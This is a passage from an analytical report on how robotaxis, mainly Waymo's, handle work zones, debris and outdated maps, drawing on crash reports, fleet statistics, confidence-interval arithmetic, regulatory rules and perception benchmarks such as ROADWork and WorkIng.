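Waymo gave no cause in either report. The second car responded to the arrow and followed the pylons, so it apparently interpreted part of the layout correctly. It may have driven on the wrong side of the pylons, where the crew was working. But if the hole was in the lane the crew had left open, a human driver might have hit it too, and the crew was partly at fault. The report is too short to show which happened.

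Teslarati's *Waymo self driving car almost drives into a trench at construction site* reports that a Waymo car in San Francisco mistakenly drove into a construction site and stopped just before an open trench. A bystander filmed the car.

On 6 August 2025 a driverless taxi from Apollo Go, the service run by the technology company Baidu, fell into a construction pit three metres deep in Chongqing, China, with a passenger inside. She was unhurt, and local people lowered a ladder to get her out. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi falls into construction pit in China, raising safety concerns* (2025) relies on Chinese media. The Standard's *Baidu self driving taxi falls into 3m pit in Chongqing* reports that witnesses said there were barricades and warning signs around the pit, but it was unclear whether the car had struck a barrier. Neither article gives a cause, and the fault would differ depending on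 whether the car broke through a fence or drove through a gap in it.

### Debris

There is little documentation of how driverless cars deal with debris. Platform Aeronaut's collection includes ten reports of Waymo cars hitting debris between June 2024 and May 2026, at recorded speeds from 10 to 63 mph. Most of the ten do not identify the object, and there may be other reports.

Waymo mentions an attempt to avoid the debris in only two of the ten. On a freeway in San Mateo in April 2026, something flew over the central barrier from the opposite carriageway and landed in the car's lane. The car began to slow but hit it. Platform Aeronaut lists the speed as 63 mph. A human driver might have done no better at that speed. In Phoenix the following month, a car doing 20 mph began to steer left around some debris but hit it with its front right side, according to Platform Aeronaut. That car had detected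 the debris and responded sensibly, but left too little room or started too late.

The other eight accounts mention neither braking nor steering. In one of them, recorded by Platform Aeronaut, a car in Arizona hit a small round object in the middle of its lane at 44 mph in June 2024. The car may not have detected the object, or may have detected it and judged it safe to drive over. The crash reports do not show which of these happened. Driving over such an object is often correct, because swerving at that speed can be more dangerous than a bump.

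### Which step failed

Waymo's November 2026 recall over officers directing traffic involved another type of failure. It followed a collision in which the car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, though the car had apparently interpreted the instruction correctly.

| Case | Stated explanation | Failing step |
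|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | Low damage score, and no hard edge in the map | Detected, misjudged as harmless |
| Towed pickup | Wrong prediction of its motion | Detected, movement misjudged |
| Flood water in San Antonio | The car slowed for the water but did not stop | Detected, handled badly; reason not published |
| Officer directing traffic | The officer was temporarily out of view | Understood at first, then handled badly |
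| Gates and chains | Detection or response | Waymo does not separate the two |
| Flood water in Atlanta | None | Not published |
| Missing pavement in Phoenix | None | Not published |
| Apollo Go pit | None | Not published |
| Debris | None | Not published |

No company has said plainly that its sensors missed the object in any of these cases. Where a company has given a usable explanation, the car had detected the hazard but misjudged it or responded badly, so better detection alone would probably not have prevented those accidents. It might have prevented some of the others, most likely those involving small debris. The explanations come from the companies whose software failed, and outsiders do not have the recordings to check them.

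### How incidents get on record

NHTSA's standing order covers crashes, so a car that drives through a closed work zone without hitting anything produces no crash report. The agency learned of the construction-zone entries in its 2024 investigation from public sources. The investigation began with 22 incidents and ended with 367 reports, 109 of them about crashes, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. Some of that increase came from extra months and a broad definition, and NHTSA had told Waymo to count multiple reports of the same incident separately. Even so, when the investigation began, the agency had probably seen only a small part of what Waymo knew.

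The order at first required a report of any physical contact, but since June 2025 it has set thresholds for reporting, so the number of reports could fall without any change in the driving.

When a driving system gets through a work zone without trouble, the event rarely becomes public. Suppose that bystanders, police and crash reports together reveal half of a system's failures at work zones, while only one smooth pass in 100,000 becomes public. Failures would then make up 98 per cent of the public record for a system that fails at one work zone in 1,000, and 99.8 per cent for a system that fails ten times as often. Someone browsing the two records would find them about equally alarming despite the tenfold difference in failure rate.

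The second system would produce more failures in total, but so would a bigger fleet. The number of cars covered by Waymo's recalls grew about tenfold between February 2024 and November 2026.

Crash reports include a few cases in which a Waymo car was driving properly when something else hit it. In Paradise Valley, Arizona, in August 2025, a car stopped for an automated flagger, a machine that holds back traffic with a movable arm, and the arm came down on the car, as Platform Aeronaut records. In San Francisco in March 2026, a car was keeping to a lane marked with temporary pylons when it and another car collided, according to Platform Aeronaut. The same month in San Antonio, a car was passing a stopped loader in a work zone when the loader swung round and hit it with its bucket, as Platform Aeronaut describes. A cautious human might have given the loader more room. These cases are too few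 to give a success rate, but they are better evidence than a promotional video because Waymo had to report them and did not pick them to look good.

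## What fleet statistics can show about rare hazards

Unlike incident records, which have no denominator, crash-rate studies divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo does very well on this measure. But most miles contain no lane closure or fallen ladder, so the rate mainly reflects ordinary driving.

### Crash rates on city streets

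The largest comparison comes from Waymo's own Safety Impact page, which covers 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The human benchmark comes from police records and traffic counts in the same counties. Waymo weights it towards the areas where its cars drive most and raises the injury figure to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

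Waymo calculates its 95 per cent confidence intervals from the Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of events. For roughly 180 injury crashes, the interval is about 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles, so chance can't explain the gap between Waymo's rate and the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the latest peer-reviewed version of the analysis, covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types.

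Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines*. They read the federal crash reports and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless Waymo crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio is 0.32 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). Insurance claims are also less frequent. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Because these methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes it hard to doubt that Waymo's cars crash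 much less often than people do on city streets.

None of these results includes a figure for work zones or debris. Waymo's comparison and the one by Teoh and colleagues also leave out freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. If one of the 2026 freeway entries had ended in a serious crash, neither comparison would have included it.

The nearest available category is single-vehicle crashes, which would include a car hitting a pole or dropping into a trench. Waymo's cars had none in which an airbag went off, compared with 54 expected at the human rate, and two with an injury, compared with 72 expected. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the rate. This requires no mileage data, so it can include every company that reports to NHTSA. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than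 for human drivers, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom hit fixed objects hard, but weaker evidence about unmapped hazards. People run off the road because they are drunk, asleep or going too fast, so a robotaxi can have far fewer of these crashes than people do even if it is bad at avoiding obstacles such as ladders. Injury-crash counts also leave out minor collisions, such as the 16 with gates, chains and similar barriers in Waymo's 2025 recall, which injured nobody. Nearly half the driverless Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had no occupants who could be injured, and neither did the one that the San Antonio flood carried into a creek.

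The IIHS sample is too small to show whether Waymo vehicles hit fixed objects less often than human drivers do. It contains one such Waymo crash, which gives a ratio of 0.15 with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 1.09.

Researchers also discard some of the most relevant incidents before counting. Teoh and colleagues removed 76 incidents as "not a crash", including cases where a car ran over small debris or was hit by a parking gate arm. Jang used a language model to code the reports and told it to exclude a suspected contact that "proved to be road debris or a pothole". These rules make sense for comparisons with human drivers, who don't call the police about such things, but they make the resulting datasets poorly suited to finding a weakness in detecting small objects.

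### What an average hides

A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still handle a rare hazard badly. Let *f* be the share of miles that run past a lane closure, *r* the crash rate on those miles and *s* the crash rate on all the others. Then

overall rate = *f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

Waymo's cars could be far more dangerous than human drivers at a rare hazard without noticeably changing their overall crash rate. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 runs past a closure, and that the cars have 37.7 injury crashes per million miles there, ten times the human benchmark, and 0.67 everywhere else. The overall rate would be 0.707, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82 per cent to 81. Over 271 million miles, the closures would account for about ten of roughly 190 injury crashes.

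The average is still the right figure for some purposes, such as deciding whether to cross town in a Waymo or drive yourself. That choice should depend on the risk of the whole trip, and closures contribute little to it. A road worker behind the cones faces the other risk, *r*, so a low rate of crashes at intersections is little reassurance.

All this assumes that bad handling leads to crashes. When a car enters a closed lane without a collision, as happened on freeways in the autumn, it adds nothing to the crash count. On a city street it even lowers the crash rate slightly, because the distance driven in the closed lane counts as crash-free miles.

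### Federal crash reports

Crash reports under NHTSA's standing order have a "Roadway Description" field that can be set to "Work Zone", according to the agency's guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025). Spilled cargo comes under another value, "Traffic Incident", together with earlier crashes and broken-down vehicles. A separate field records what the car hit. Its options include a pole or tree, an animal and "other fixed object", but not debris, a cone, a hole or flood water, so these are recorded as "other" and explained in the text.

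Anyone can filter NHTSA's crash data for crashes in work zones. But that count does not give a crash rate on its own, because companies do not have to report how many work zones their cars passed, or even how many miles they drove. NHTSA warns users that it has not adjusted the data for exposure.

The written narratives are no substitute for the fields. Jang found that the narratives for 18 per cent of crashes in which an airbag deployed did not mention it, which caused the language model to classify those crashes as too minor for a police report. Companies could also leave out road works, and a keyword search would then miss those crashes. Jang's coding scheme has entries for lighting, speed limit and type of junction but none for work zones.

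NHTSA staff have produced the most useful classification of crashes involving obstacles. The presentation *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) analyzes 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025, across all companies. In 127 of them, a light vehicle under its driving system's control ran forward into something other than moving traffic. Based on the presentation's percentages, debris on the road was a factor in about 25 of these crashes, chains, cables or ropes in about 15, and automatic gate arms in about 11. In one case, a piece of debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the car drove on.

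About 25 debris crashes in four years would be reassuring if the cars had met debris thousands of times, but the analysis has no figure for how often they did. It also does not break the crashes down by work zone. Most of the federal record concerns other people's driving. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), which uses the same data, reports that the automated car was stationary in about 60 per cent of the crashes with its system engaged.

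The 2025 change to the reporting thresholds should affect reports of obstacle crashes less than reports of other crashes. Under the amended order, as NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) describes it, a company doesn't have to report a crash with minor damage if another vehicle hit its car. It must still report a crash with property damage if its car was the only vehicle involved or struck an object, even if the damage is under $1,000.

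### California's test reports and new rules

For years, California has collected a record that does not depend on crashes. Companies testing in the state must report each "disengagement", in which the safety driver takes over because of a technical failure or some other concern, such as the car heading for a row of cones. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), test cars covered more than nine million miles in the year to November 2025.

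Disengagement reports are of limited use. Waymo's paid driverless service runs under a deployment permit, which does not require companies to report disengagements. The descriptions are also poor. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) examined the 2022 and 2023 reports and found distinct descriptions in only 4 per cent of them. Drivers initiated 86 per cent of the disengagements, in some cases out of caution, so a high count can reflect either a weak system or a cautious driver. The DMV says the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

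California approved new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists new reporting on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled, along with broader crash reporting. The department's February proposal defined hard braking as a slowdown of at least three metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above five metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. It called for hard-braking reports from testing only, and for immobilisation reports from both driverless testing and paid service.

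Three cars could mishandle the same coned-off lane and be treated differently under these measures. The first can't work out the cones, stops and blocks traffic until help comes, which the company reports as an immobilisation. The second, a test car, sees the cones late and brakes hard, which the company also reports. The third drives between the cones at a steady 60 mph and comes out at the far end. This is the most dangerous of the three mistakes but the least likely to appear in the data, because the car neither stopped nor braked and its system detected no failure. The 2026 rules also introduced notices that police can issue to the company for moving violations, but an officer would have to be at the closure to see this one.

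### How many clean passes are enough

Suppose Waymo wanted to show that its cars fail at fewer than one closure in 1,000. If the true failure rate is *p* and the encounters are independent, the probability of *n* clean passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean passes, and more if there are any failures.

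| Failures seen | Passes needed to show fewer than 1 in 1,000 | Passes needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 11 | 18,200 | 182,000 |

Waymo's November recall report listed eleven entries into freeway closures over 40 days. The company would need about 18,200 independent encounters with freeway closures in that period to claim a rate below one entry per 1,000 encounters.

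By the same rule, fleet statistics give strong evidence about more common crashes. People have a single-vehicle crash with an airbag deployment about once every five million miles. Over the hundreds of millions of miles that Waymo's cars have driven, human drivers would have had 54 such crashes, and Waymo's cars had none. Dividing 3 by 54 gives about 0.06, so with 95 per cent confidence their rate is at most 6 per cent of the human one.

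The calculation for closures depends on conditions that a real fleet may not meet. The closures must resemble the ones the cars will face later, and the software must stay the same. Waymo updated its freeway software in June and again in November. Clean passes before an update are some evidence about the new version, but an update can introduce faults. The passes must also be independent of each other, which is the hardest condition to satisfy because every car with the same software tends to make the same mistake.

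### Sixteen entries on four dates

Waymo's two freeway recalls include 24 entries, 16 of which have an exact date. The report on file with NHTSA places 13 of those on three dates in the spring, with one, five and seven cars. The other three were on 9 November.

Sixteen independent failures would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 26 for the expected number in a period like this one, so the upper end would be less than three times the lower. But if each date represents one closure that the software could not handle, there were four independent failures, and the interval runs from about 1 to 10, with the upper end roughly nine times the lower.

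Clustering also affects what anyone can learn about causes. Imagine that engineers go through the 16 recordings to estimate what share of the entries came from failing to recognise the work zone. If all the cars on a given date failed for the same reason, the recordings provide as much information as this number of independent ones:

16² ÷ (1² + 5² + 7² + 3²) = 256 ÷ 84 ≈ 3

With a correlation of 0.5 between cars on the same date, the answer is about five. Waymo does not give exact locations, and the five Phoenix cars may have passed signs at several different ramps, so there could be more than four distinct closures, though probably far fewer than 16.

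Successes cluster in the same way, which matters more for any future claim that Waymo has fixed the problem. Suppose the company reports 3,000 clean passes, made up of 50 cars passing each of 60 closures. If a closure's layout determines whether the software can handle it, the sample size is 60, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/60, or one closure in 20. If all 3,000 passes were independent, the bound would be one in 1,000, which is 50 times lower.

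Closures are therefore a better unit than cars or miles. A thousand miles of freeway might include ten closures one night and none the next, and a count of cars depends on how many Waymo sent down that road. The software has to generalise across different layouts of cones and signs, so if a crew moves the cones halfway through the night, the new layout should count as another closure.

The number of cars still matters to the road crew, because seven cars driving through a closure are worse than one. A larger fleet is also more likely to have at least one car enter any given closure. A useful report would give the number of cars that approached each closure and the number that entered it.

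### How often people crash in work zones

People also drive into work zones, so a fair assessment would compare how often Waymo's cars do it with how often people do. Figures for fatal crashes are easy to find. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS for Work Zone Safety* reports 763 fatal crashes in American work zones in 2024, with 850 deaths. Fatal work-zone crashes rose by 46 per cent between 2010 and 2024, compared with 20 per cent for fatal crashes overall. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 2026) reports that deaths fell by about 6 per cent from 2023 to 2024, while speeding was a factor in a growing share of the fatal crashes.

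A death rate for miles driven in work zones is harder to find. *WZPlanner* (2026), which presents a path planner for work zones, quotes an FHWA figure of about one work-zone death per four billion vehicle-miles. That figure is the wrong baseline because it apparently counts all driving, not just miles in work zones. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, and 891 people died in work zones that year, which gives a similar rate of one death per 3.6 billion miles of all driving. If one mile in 100 runs through a work zone, the rate on those miles is about one death per 36 million, and if it is one in 1,000, the rate is one per 3.6 million.

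Work-zone deaths are also far too rare to be a practical test of a robotaxi fleet. By the 3/*n* rule, Waymo would need to drive about 12 billion miles without one to show that its rate is no worse than one per four billion miles. At four million miles a week, that would take nearly 60 years.

Less serious crashes are more common, but broad definitions make them harder to use as a benchmark. The Mass Crash Report Manual's *Work Zone Related*, a guide for Massachusetts police, lets officers count a crash in the queue before the first warning sign as work-zone related. A National Academies report describes a study in which the work zone directly influenced only 23 per cent of 6,424 work-zone crashes. A benchmark that included all of them could make human drivers look up to four times worse at handling work zones than they are, although the work zone may have contributed to the other 77 per cent.

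Location also makes it hard to benchmark work-zone crashes. The federal sample of police-reported crashes supports only national estimates for work zones, according to the National Work Zone Safety Information Clearinghouse. Waymo argues against using national averages as a benchmark because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

Police data have the same main gap as the robotaxi data, because both omit mistakes that don't lead to a crash. A person who drives through a row of cones at night, realises the mistake and leaves without hitting anything does not appear in a crash file.

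### The exposure data that a fair comparison needs

The IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require every operator to report its mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. Analysts could then calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, but the data would not show how many closures any company's vehicles encountered.

Comparing failures per mile could even be unfair to Waymo. The company says its fleet drives proportionally about four times as many overnight miles as the average person, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Crews often close freeway lanes at night, so a Waymo car may well meet more closures per mile than a human driver. Human mileage figures are annual averages, and Waymo says it can't adjust its benchmark for the time of day. Comparing failures per closure would avoid the problem.

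Measuring how well the cars handle road closures would require a list of closures with their positions, hours and layouts, including the unplanned ones that never reach an agency's feed. For each closure, Waymo would have to add how many cars approached, how many entered, how many needed remote assistance and which software they ran. Cars that took another street because the company already knew about the closure would need to be counted separately, since they did not have to interpret any cones.

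Under California's new rules, local officials can send operators an electronic boundary around an emergency, and operators must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it. Because the boundary has a known place and time, an operator can count the cars inside it and those that enter afterwards. A similar boundary around each planned lane closure would let operators count entries just as easily, whether or not they ended in a crash.

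Waymo may be able to get comparison data on human drivers from its own cars' recordings. A car that passes a closure records the vehicles around it as well as the cones, so with enough recordings, the company could count how many human drivers went through the same cones on the same night.

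## Tests of recognising work zones and outdated maps

Perception tests can show how many closures a car recognises, which fleet records do not. People label every cone and barrier in a set of recordings, and researchers count how many a model finds. A car can detect that the road has changed either by recognising the work zone itself or by detecting a mismatch between its sensor data and its map. Researchers test these two abilities separately.

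Most of the published scores come from research models trained on far less data than a robotaxi company has. The scores are therefore a better guide to which parts of the task are hard than to how well Waymo's cars perform it.

### What the software has to recognise

A car approaching a lane closure may pass cones, barrels, upright panels, concrete barriers, fences, parked diggers and workers on foot. It also passes temporary instruction signs and arrow boards, which are panels of lights that form an arrow pointing towards the open lane. The software has to recognise all of these and then work out the boundary of the closed area, which is not painted on the road.

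Standard driving datasets are poor preparation for recognising work zones. According to *WZPlanner*, BDD100K has 100,000 samples but no classes for work-zone objects, and nuScenes has three. If a dataset has no class for arrow boards, a model can score perfectly on it and still ignore them. Road works are also scarce in this data. According to *ROADWork* (Ghosh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), 19 of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes contain a work zone.

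*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) is the largest attempt to fill the gap. It labels 15 kinds of object in images from 18 American cities and records the direction of each arrow board and the wording of the signs, which carry 360 different texts. The current version has 4,375 videos and 9,650 labelled images.

The team took about a third of the original images with a phone while driving around Pittsburgh. For the rest, it ran two object detectors, one of them trained to find cones, over road-inspection videos and picked the best of roughly 100,000 candidate frames by hand. This probably makes the dataset easier than real driving, because work zones that the detectors missed were unlikely to be included. Nearly all the original images were taken in daytime and good weather, but the team later added a smaller set with rain, fog, snow and darkness.

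### How the scores work

Intersection-over-union (IoU) measures how well a predicted box matches the box around the real object. It is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a cone fills a box 20 pixels wide and 40 high, and the model draws a box of the same size 5 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 15 × 40 = 600 pixels and together cover 1,000, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction counts as a hit if the minimum IoU is set at 0.5, but as a miss if it is set at 0.75.

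Average precision (AP) combines hits, misses and false alarms in one number. Imagine a picture with four cones, in which the model reports five boxes. In order of the model's confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes match cones, and the third and fifth match nothing. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right. It stands at 1 when the model finds the first cone, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The fourth cone, which the model never finds, counts as zero:

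AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.69

Researchers usually average this over all classes to get the mean average precision (mAP), and often also over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95. Some multiply the result by 100. Under the nuScenes rules, 3D tests match objects by the distance between their centres instead of by IoU, so a 3D score of 0.76 and a 2D score of 38 are not on the same scale.

### From one city or road to another

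Three general-purpose detectors trained on web-scale image collections scored between 0.2 and 4.2 out of 100 on ROADWork's objects. Two standard models reached 29.9 and 36.4 after training on ROADWork.

Part of the initial failure came from naming objects wrongly. Ghosh and colleagues based their labels on the outlines drawn by one of these general detectors, but discarded its category names because so many were wrong. The detector evidently located many objects but misidentified them. Such errors still matter for a car, because it should respond differently to a barrel than to a rubbish bin.

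Training in one city does not fully prepare a model for another. The team trained detectors on images from one city and tested them on the others, using methods designed to help a model adapt. At a lenient IoU threshold of 0.5, the detectors fell short of the best achievable score by 5.4 points for cones, 12.6 for barrels and 20.7 for vertical panels. This order makes sense because cones look much the same everywhere, while panels vary from city to city.

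Reading signs is harder still. A specialised text reader got 56 per cent of the words on temporary signs right, but only 13 per cent on signs that occupied less than 32 by 32 pixels. Cropping and enlarging each sign first raised the figure for these small signs to 32 per cent. Signs that look this small are usually far away, and a car at freeway speed needs to read them from that distance. GPT-4o got 12 per cent right across all signs and Gemini 2.5 Flash under 5 per cent, largely because they could not locate the text. Both models are now old, and their successors may do much better.

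ROADWork's labels are flat outlines on photographs, but a planner needs positions in metres. Two newer datasets provide these positions. *WorkZone3D* (2026) has 21,650 samples from a car with six lidars, recorded by day and night and in rain and snow. It labels cones, barrels and other channelisers (devices that guide traffic). Its baseline model combines camera and lidar data because distant cones often return very few laser points.

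Software made the labels by using a model to find each cone in the camera image, picking out the lidar points that fell on it, and placing a box of standard size around them. The researchers compared the results with human labels on 25 data points, a small check for a dataset of this size. Automatic labels also hide some failures, because a detector isn't penalised for missing a cone that the labelling model missed too.

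*WorkIng* (Xie, Rößle and colleagues, October 2026) describes a dataset of over 12,000 labelled frames, with 227,399 3D boxes drawn by people. The data come from a car that drove 32 km through and around a German motorway work zone, 19.3 km by day and 12.7 km by night. A crew had closed one carriageway and moved all the traffic to the other. The car had six cameras, a 128-channel lidar and satellite positioning accurate to about a centimetre.

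The researchers tested three existing detectors and measured how much each kind of training data helped. The training data included DrivIng, a dataset recorded with similar sensors on ordinary roads, and scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The table gives the mAP on the real work zone, by day and then by night.

| Training data | Lidar only (CenterPoint) | Cameras only (PETR) | Both (BEVFusion) |
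|---|---|---|---|
| The real work zone | 0.76 / 0.78 | 0.37 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.78 |
| Ordinary driving | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.11 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.24 |
| Simulation | 0.13 / 0.25 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.19 |
| All three | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.41 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.88 |

A lidar model trained only on ordinary roads scored about 40 per cent lower in the work zone, and the combined model almost failed completely by day. Some of this loss came from the change in road type rather than the road works, as the test car averaged 67 to 77 km/h on the motorway but under 40 km/h in the ordinary recordings.

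Simulated scenes were nearly useless as the only training data but helpful when added to real ones. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern with ROADWork's photographs. Mask DINO, a model that outlines objects, scored 5.65 after training on simulated scenes, 38.0 on real ones and 43.2 on both. An older model, Mask R-CNN, also gained five points from the added simulation, but its score at the lenient IoU threshold rose by only about one point. It found few additional objects and mostly drew tighter outlines, which matter less on the road than finding more objects.

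The scores on real data look good, especially for the class that *WorkIng* calls "barrier", where lidar alone reached 0.86 by day and 0.92 by night. But the test was easier than the scores suggest, because most test pieces lie next to a stretch on which the models trained. The researchers cut each recording into 50 pieces a few hundred metres long and put a tenth of them in the test set. All the boxes also come from one construction site. *WorkIng* names this as the dataset's main limitation and explains that releasing recordings of German work zones requires official approval.

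The labels also leave out much of what the car has to recognise. All of the roughly 69,000 labelled work-zone objects are classed as "barrier", and there is no class for signs or arrow boards. The dataset tracks 53 pedestrians by day and two by night, so the researchers left pedestrians out of the night-time score. The dataset therefore cannot show how well the models detect workers in the dark.

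### From single cones to a closure

A high AP shows that a model finds most of the objects, but not that it can identify which lane they close. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, built a system that attempts this second step, using a test car in Berlin. It detects panels, barriers and cones with a camera, finds their positions with lidar and joins neighbouring objects into the outline of one site, which it places to within half a metre. It groups panels that stand no more than 12 metres apart, since German crews typically space them 10 metres apart.

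If a detector finds 19 of the 20 panels in a row that closes a lane, with no false alarms, its AP is 0.95. Missing a panel in the middle of the row leaves a 20-metre gap, which exceeds the limit, so the outline splits into two sites with an apparent opening between them. This could send a car into the work area. Missing the last panel only makes the outline slightly short, but the AP is the same.

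Wullrich and colleagues report that long sites sometimes split like this until the car has seen the objects in the middle often enough for the software to merge the two parts. Joining objects too readily causes the opposite error. *WZPlanner* describes an older grouping method that could merge cones on both sides of a road into a single barrier and report an open road as blocked.

A system that detects every cone must still work out whether the cones mark a closure. Cones stacked in a car park, for example, do not. To find work zones in other datasets, Ghosh and colleagues required an image to contain at least three work-zone objects of at least two kinds, covering at least a tenth of the picture. This rule is sensible for searching an archive, but it would miss a freeway lane closed with cones alone.

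Some instructions also change while in view. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds a sign that reads "STOP", then turns it to "SLOW" once a truck has passed. A detector can score full marks for identifying the worker and the sign throughout without registering that the instruction has changed.

ROADWork's closest test of whether a model understands a whole scene is to have it describe the work zone in words. The researchers scored the descriptions on whether they named the same objects, properties and spatial relations as a human's. LLaVA, a vision-language model, scored 9.9 out of 100 before training on such descriptions and 42.7 afterwards, but it began to include objects that were not there. Giving it a list of detected objects raised the score to 46.6 and reduced these errors. A description can still score most of the marks if it puts the cones on the wrong side of the road. *WorkDrive*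 (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer vision-language models tested on ROADWork scenes, which detected cones and barriers but failed to connect them to the right path. This weakness resembles the Waymo incident of 2021, when the software located every cone but failed to identify their purpose.

### Comparing the map with the road

In principle, a car could detect a changed road without recognising a single cone. Map-change detection compares what the map predicts with what the sensors record, and usually works like this:

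1. The car determines its exact position on the map.
2. The software takes the mapped lanes and crossings nearby and draws them as they would look from the car's camera or from directly above.
3. It lines up this drawing with the current camera image or lidar data.
4. A neural network estimates whether the two still match.
5. If the estimated chance of a mismatch exceeds a threshold, the software flags that part of the map as outdated.

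*Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real changes for testing whether a system can detect an outdated map. Lambert and Hays searched thousands of hours of driving by the fleet of Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, and assembled 1,043 recordings of about 54 seconds each from six North American cities. Just over 200 contain a real change. Because real changes were rare, they kept them for testing and trained models on correct maps that they had altered, for example by deleting a crossing. The models detected real changes, but considerably less well than artificial ones.

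The study also estimated how often maps go out of date. Lambert and Hays divided each city into squares 30 metres wide. Over five months, lanes or crossings changed in about seven of every 1,000 squares in Pittsburgh and in fewer than one in every 1,000 in Palo Alto. The chance that a square on a car's route had changed was about one in 18,000, or roughly one changed square every 340 miles.

These figures cover permanent changes on city streets. Lambert and Hays left out lanes closed with cones or barriers, arguing that object detectors should handle them, although they note that temporary changes are much more common in cities. The division makes sense because a crew that puts cones along a lane overnight leaves the paint and kerb where they were, so a system that compares lane markings with the map would miss the closure. This kind of map-change detection can help after a contractor has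 repainted a road, but it offers no backup to recognising the cones in the freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

### Correcting and building maps while driving

More recent systems both detect changes and repair the map. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at Cainiao, the logistics arm of the Chinese company Alibaba. The car's model compares the sensor data with the stored map and sorts map elements into matching, outdated and new. A stored line that the sensors do not support gets a low confidence score and is dropped. The matching elements also help the car locate itself. A server then merges the observations of many cars into a shared map.

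The merging step weights each observation by its precision, and a simplified example shows why the sorting has to come first. Say that the stored map puts a lane edge at 0 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and that a crew has moved the edge by 1 metre. A passing car measures the new position with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, so the weights are 100 for the map and about 11 for the car:

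new position = (100 × 0 + 11 × 1) ÷ (100 + 11) ≈ 0.1 metres

After nine cars, the map puts the edge at 0.5 metres, where no edge has ever been. A system that first recognises the old line as outdated can delete that line and start afresh. *SceneEdited* (2025), a test of updating 3D maps of a whole city from new photographs, treats an explicit change-detection step as optional in theory but useful in many practical systems.

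Other researchers want the car to build the map from scratch as it drives, which would leave nothing to go out of date. Scores for this have risen quickly, but they depend heavily on whether the test locations also appear in the training data. *MapLightning* (October 2026) reported an mAP, a score that counts a line as correct if it runs close enough to the real one, of 77.7 on the original nuScenes test. The score was 45.8 when the same data was divided to keep the training and test locations apart. Research cited in *D2HDMap* (2026) calls the problem with the original division data leakage, because a model can recognise a street from its training data and reproduce the map from memory.

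A car at a new closure is in the second situation, because the layout did not exist when the model was trained, so the lower score is the relevant one. Even that score may overstate performance, since lines between lanes, which matter most for choosing a lane, scored only 36.1. The size of the drop depends on the data. On Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, the gap between the two divisions was much smaller, at 78.0 against 74.1.

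The main test area also reaches only about 30 metres ahead of the car, or one second of driving at 65 miles an hour. *MapLightning* gives results for a larger area too, reaching about 50 metres ahead, where the nuScenes score falls to 42.1.

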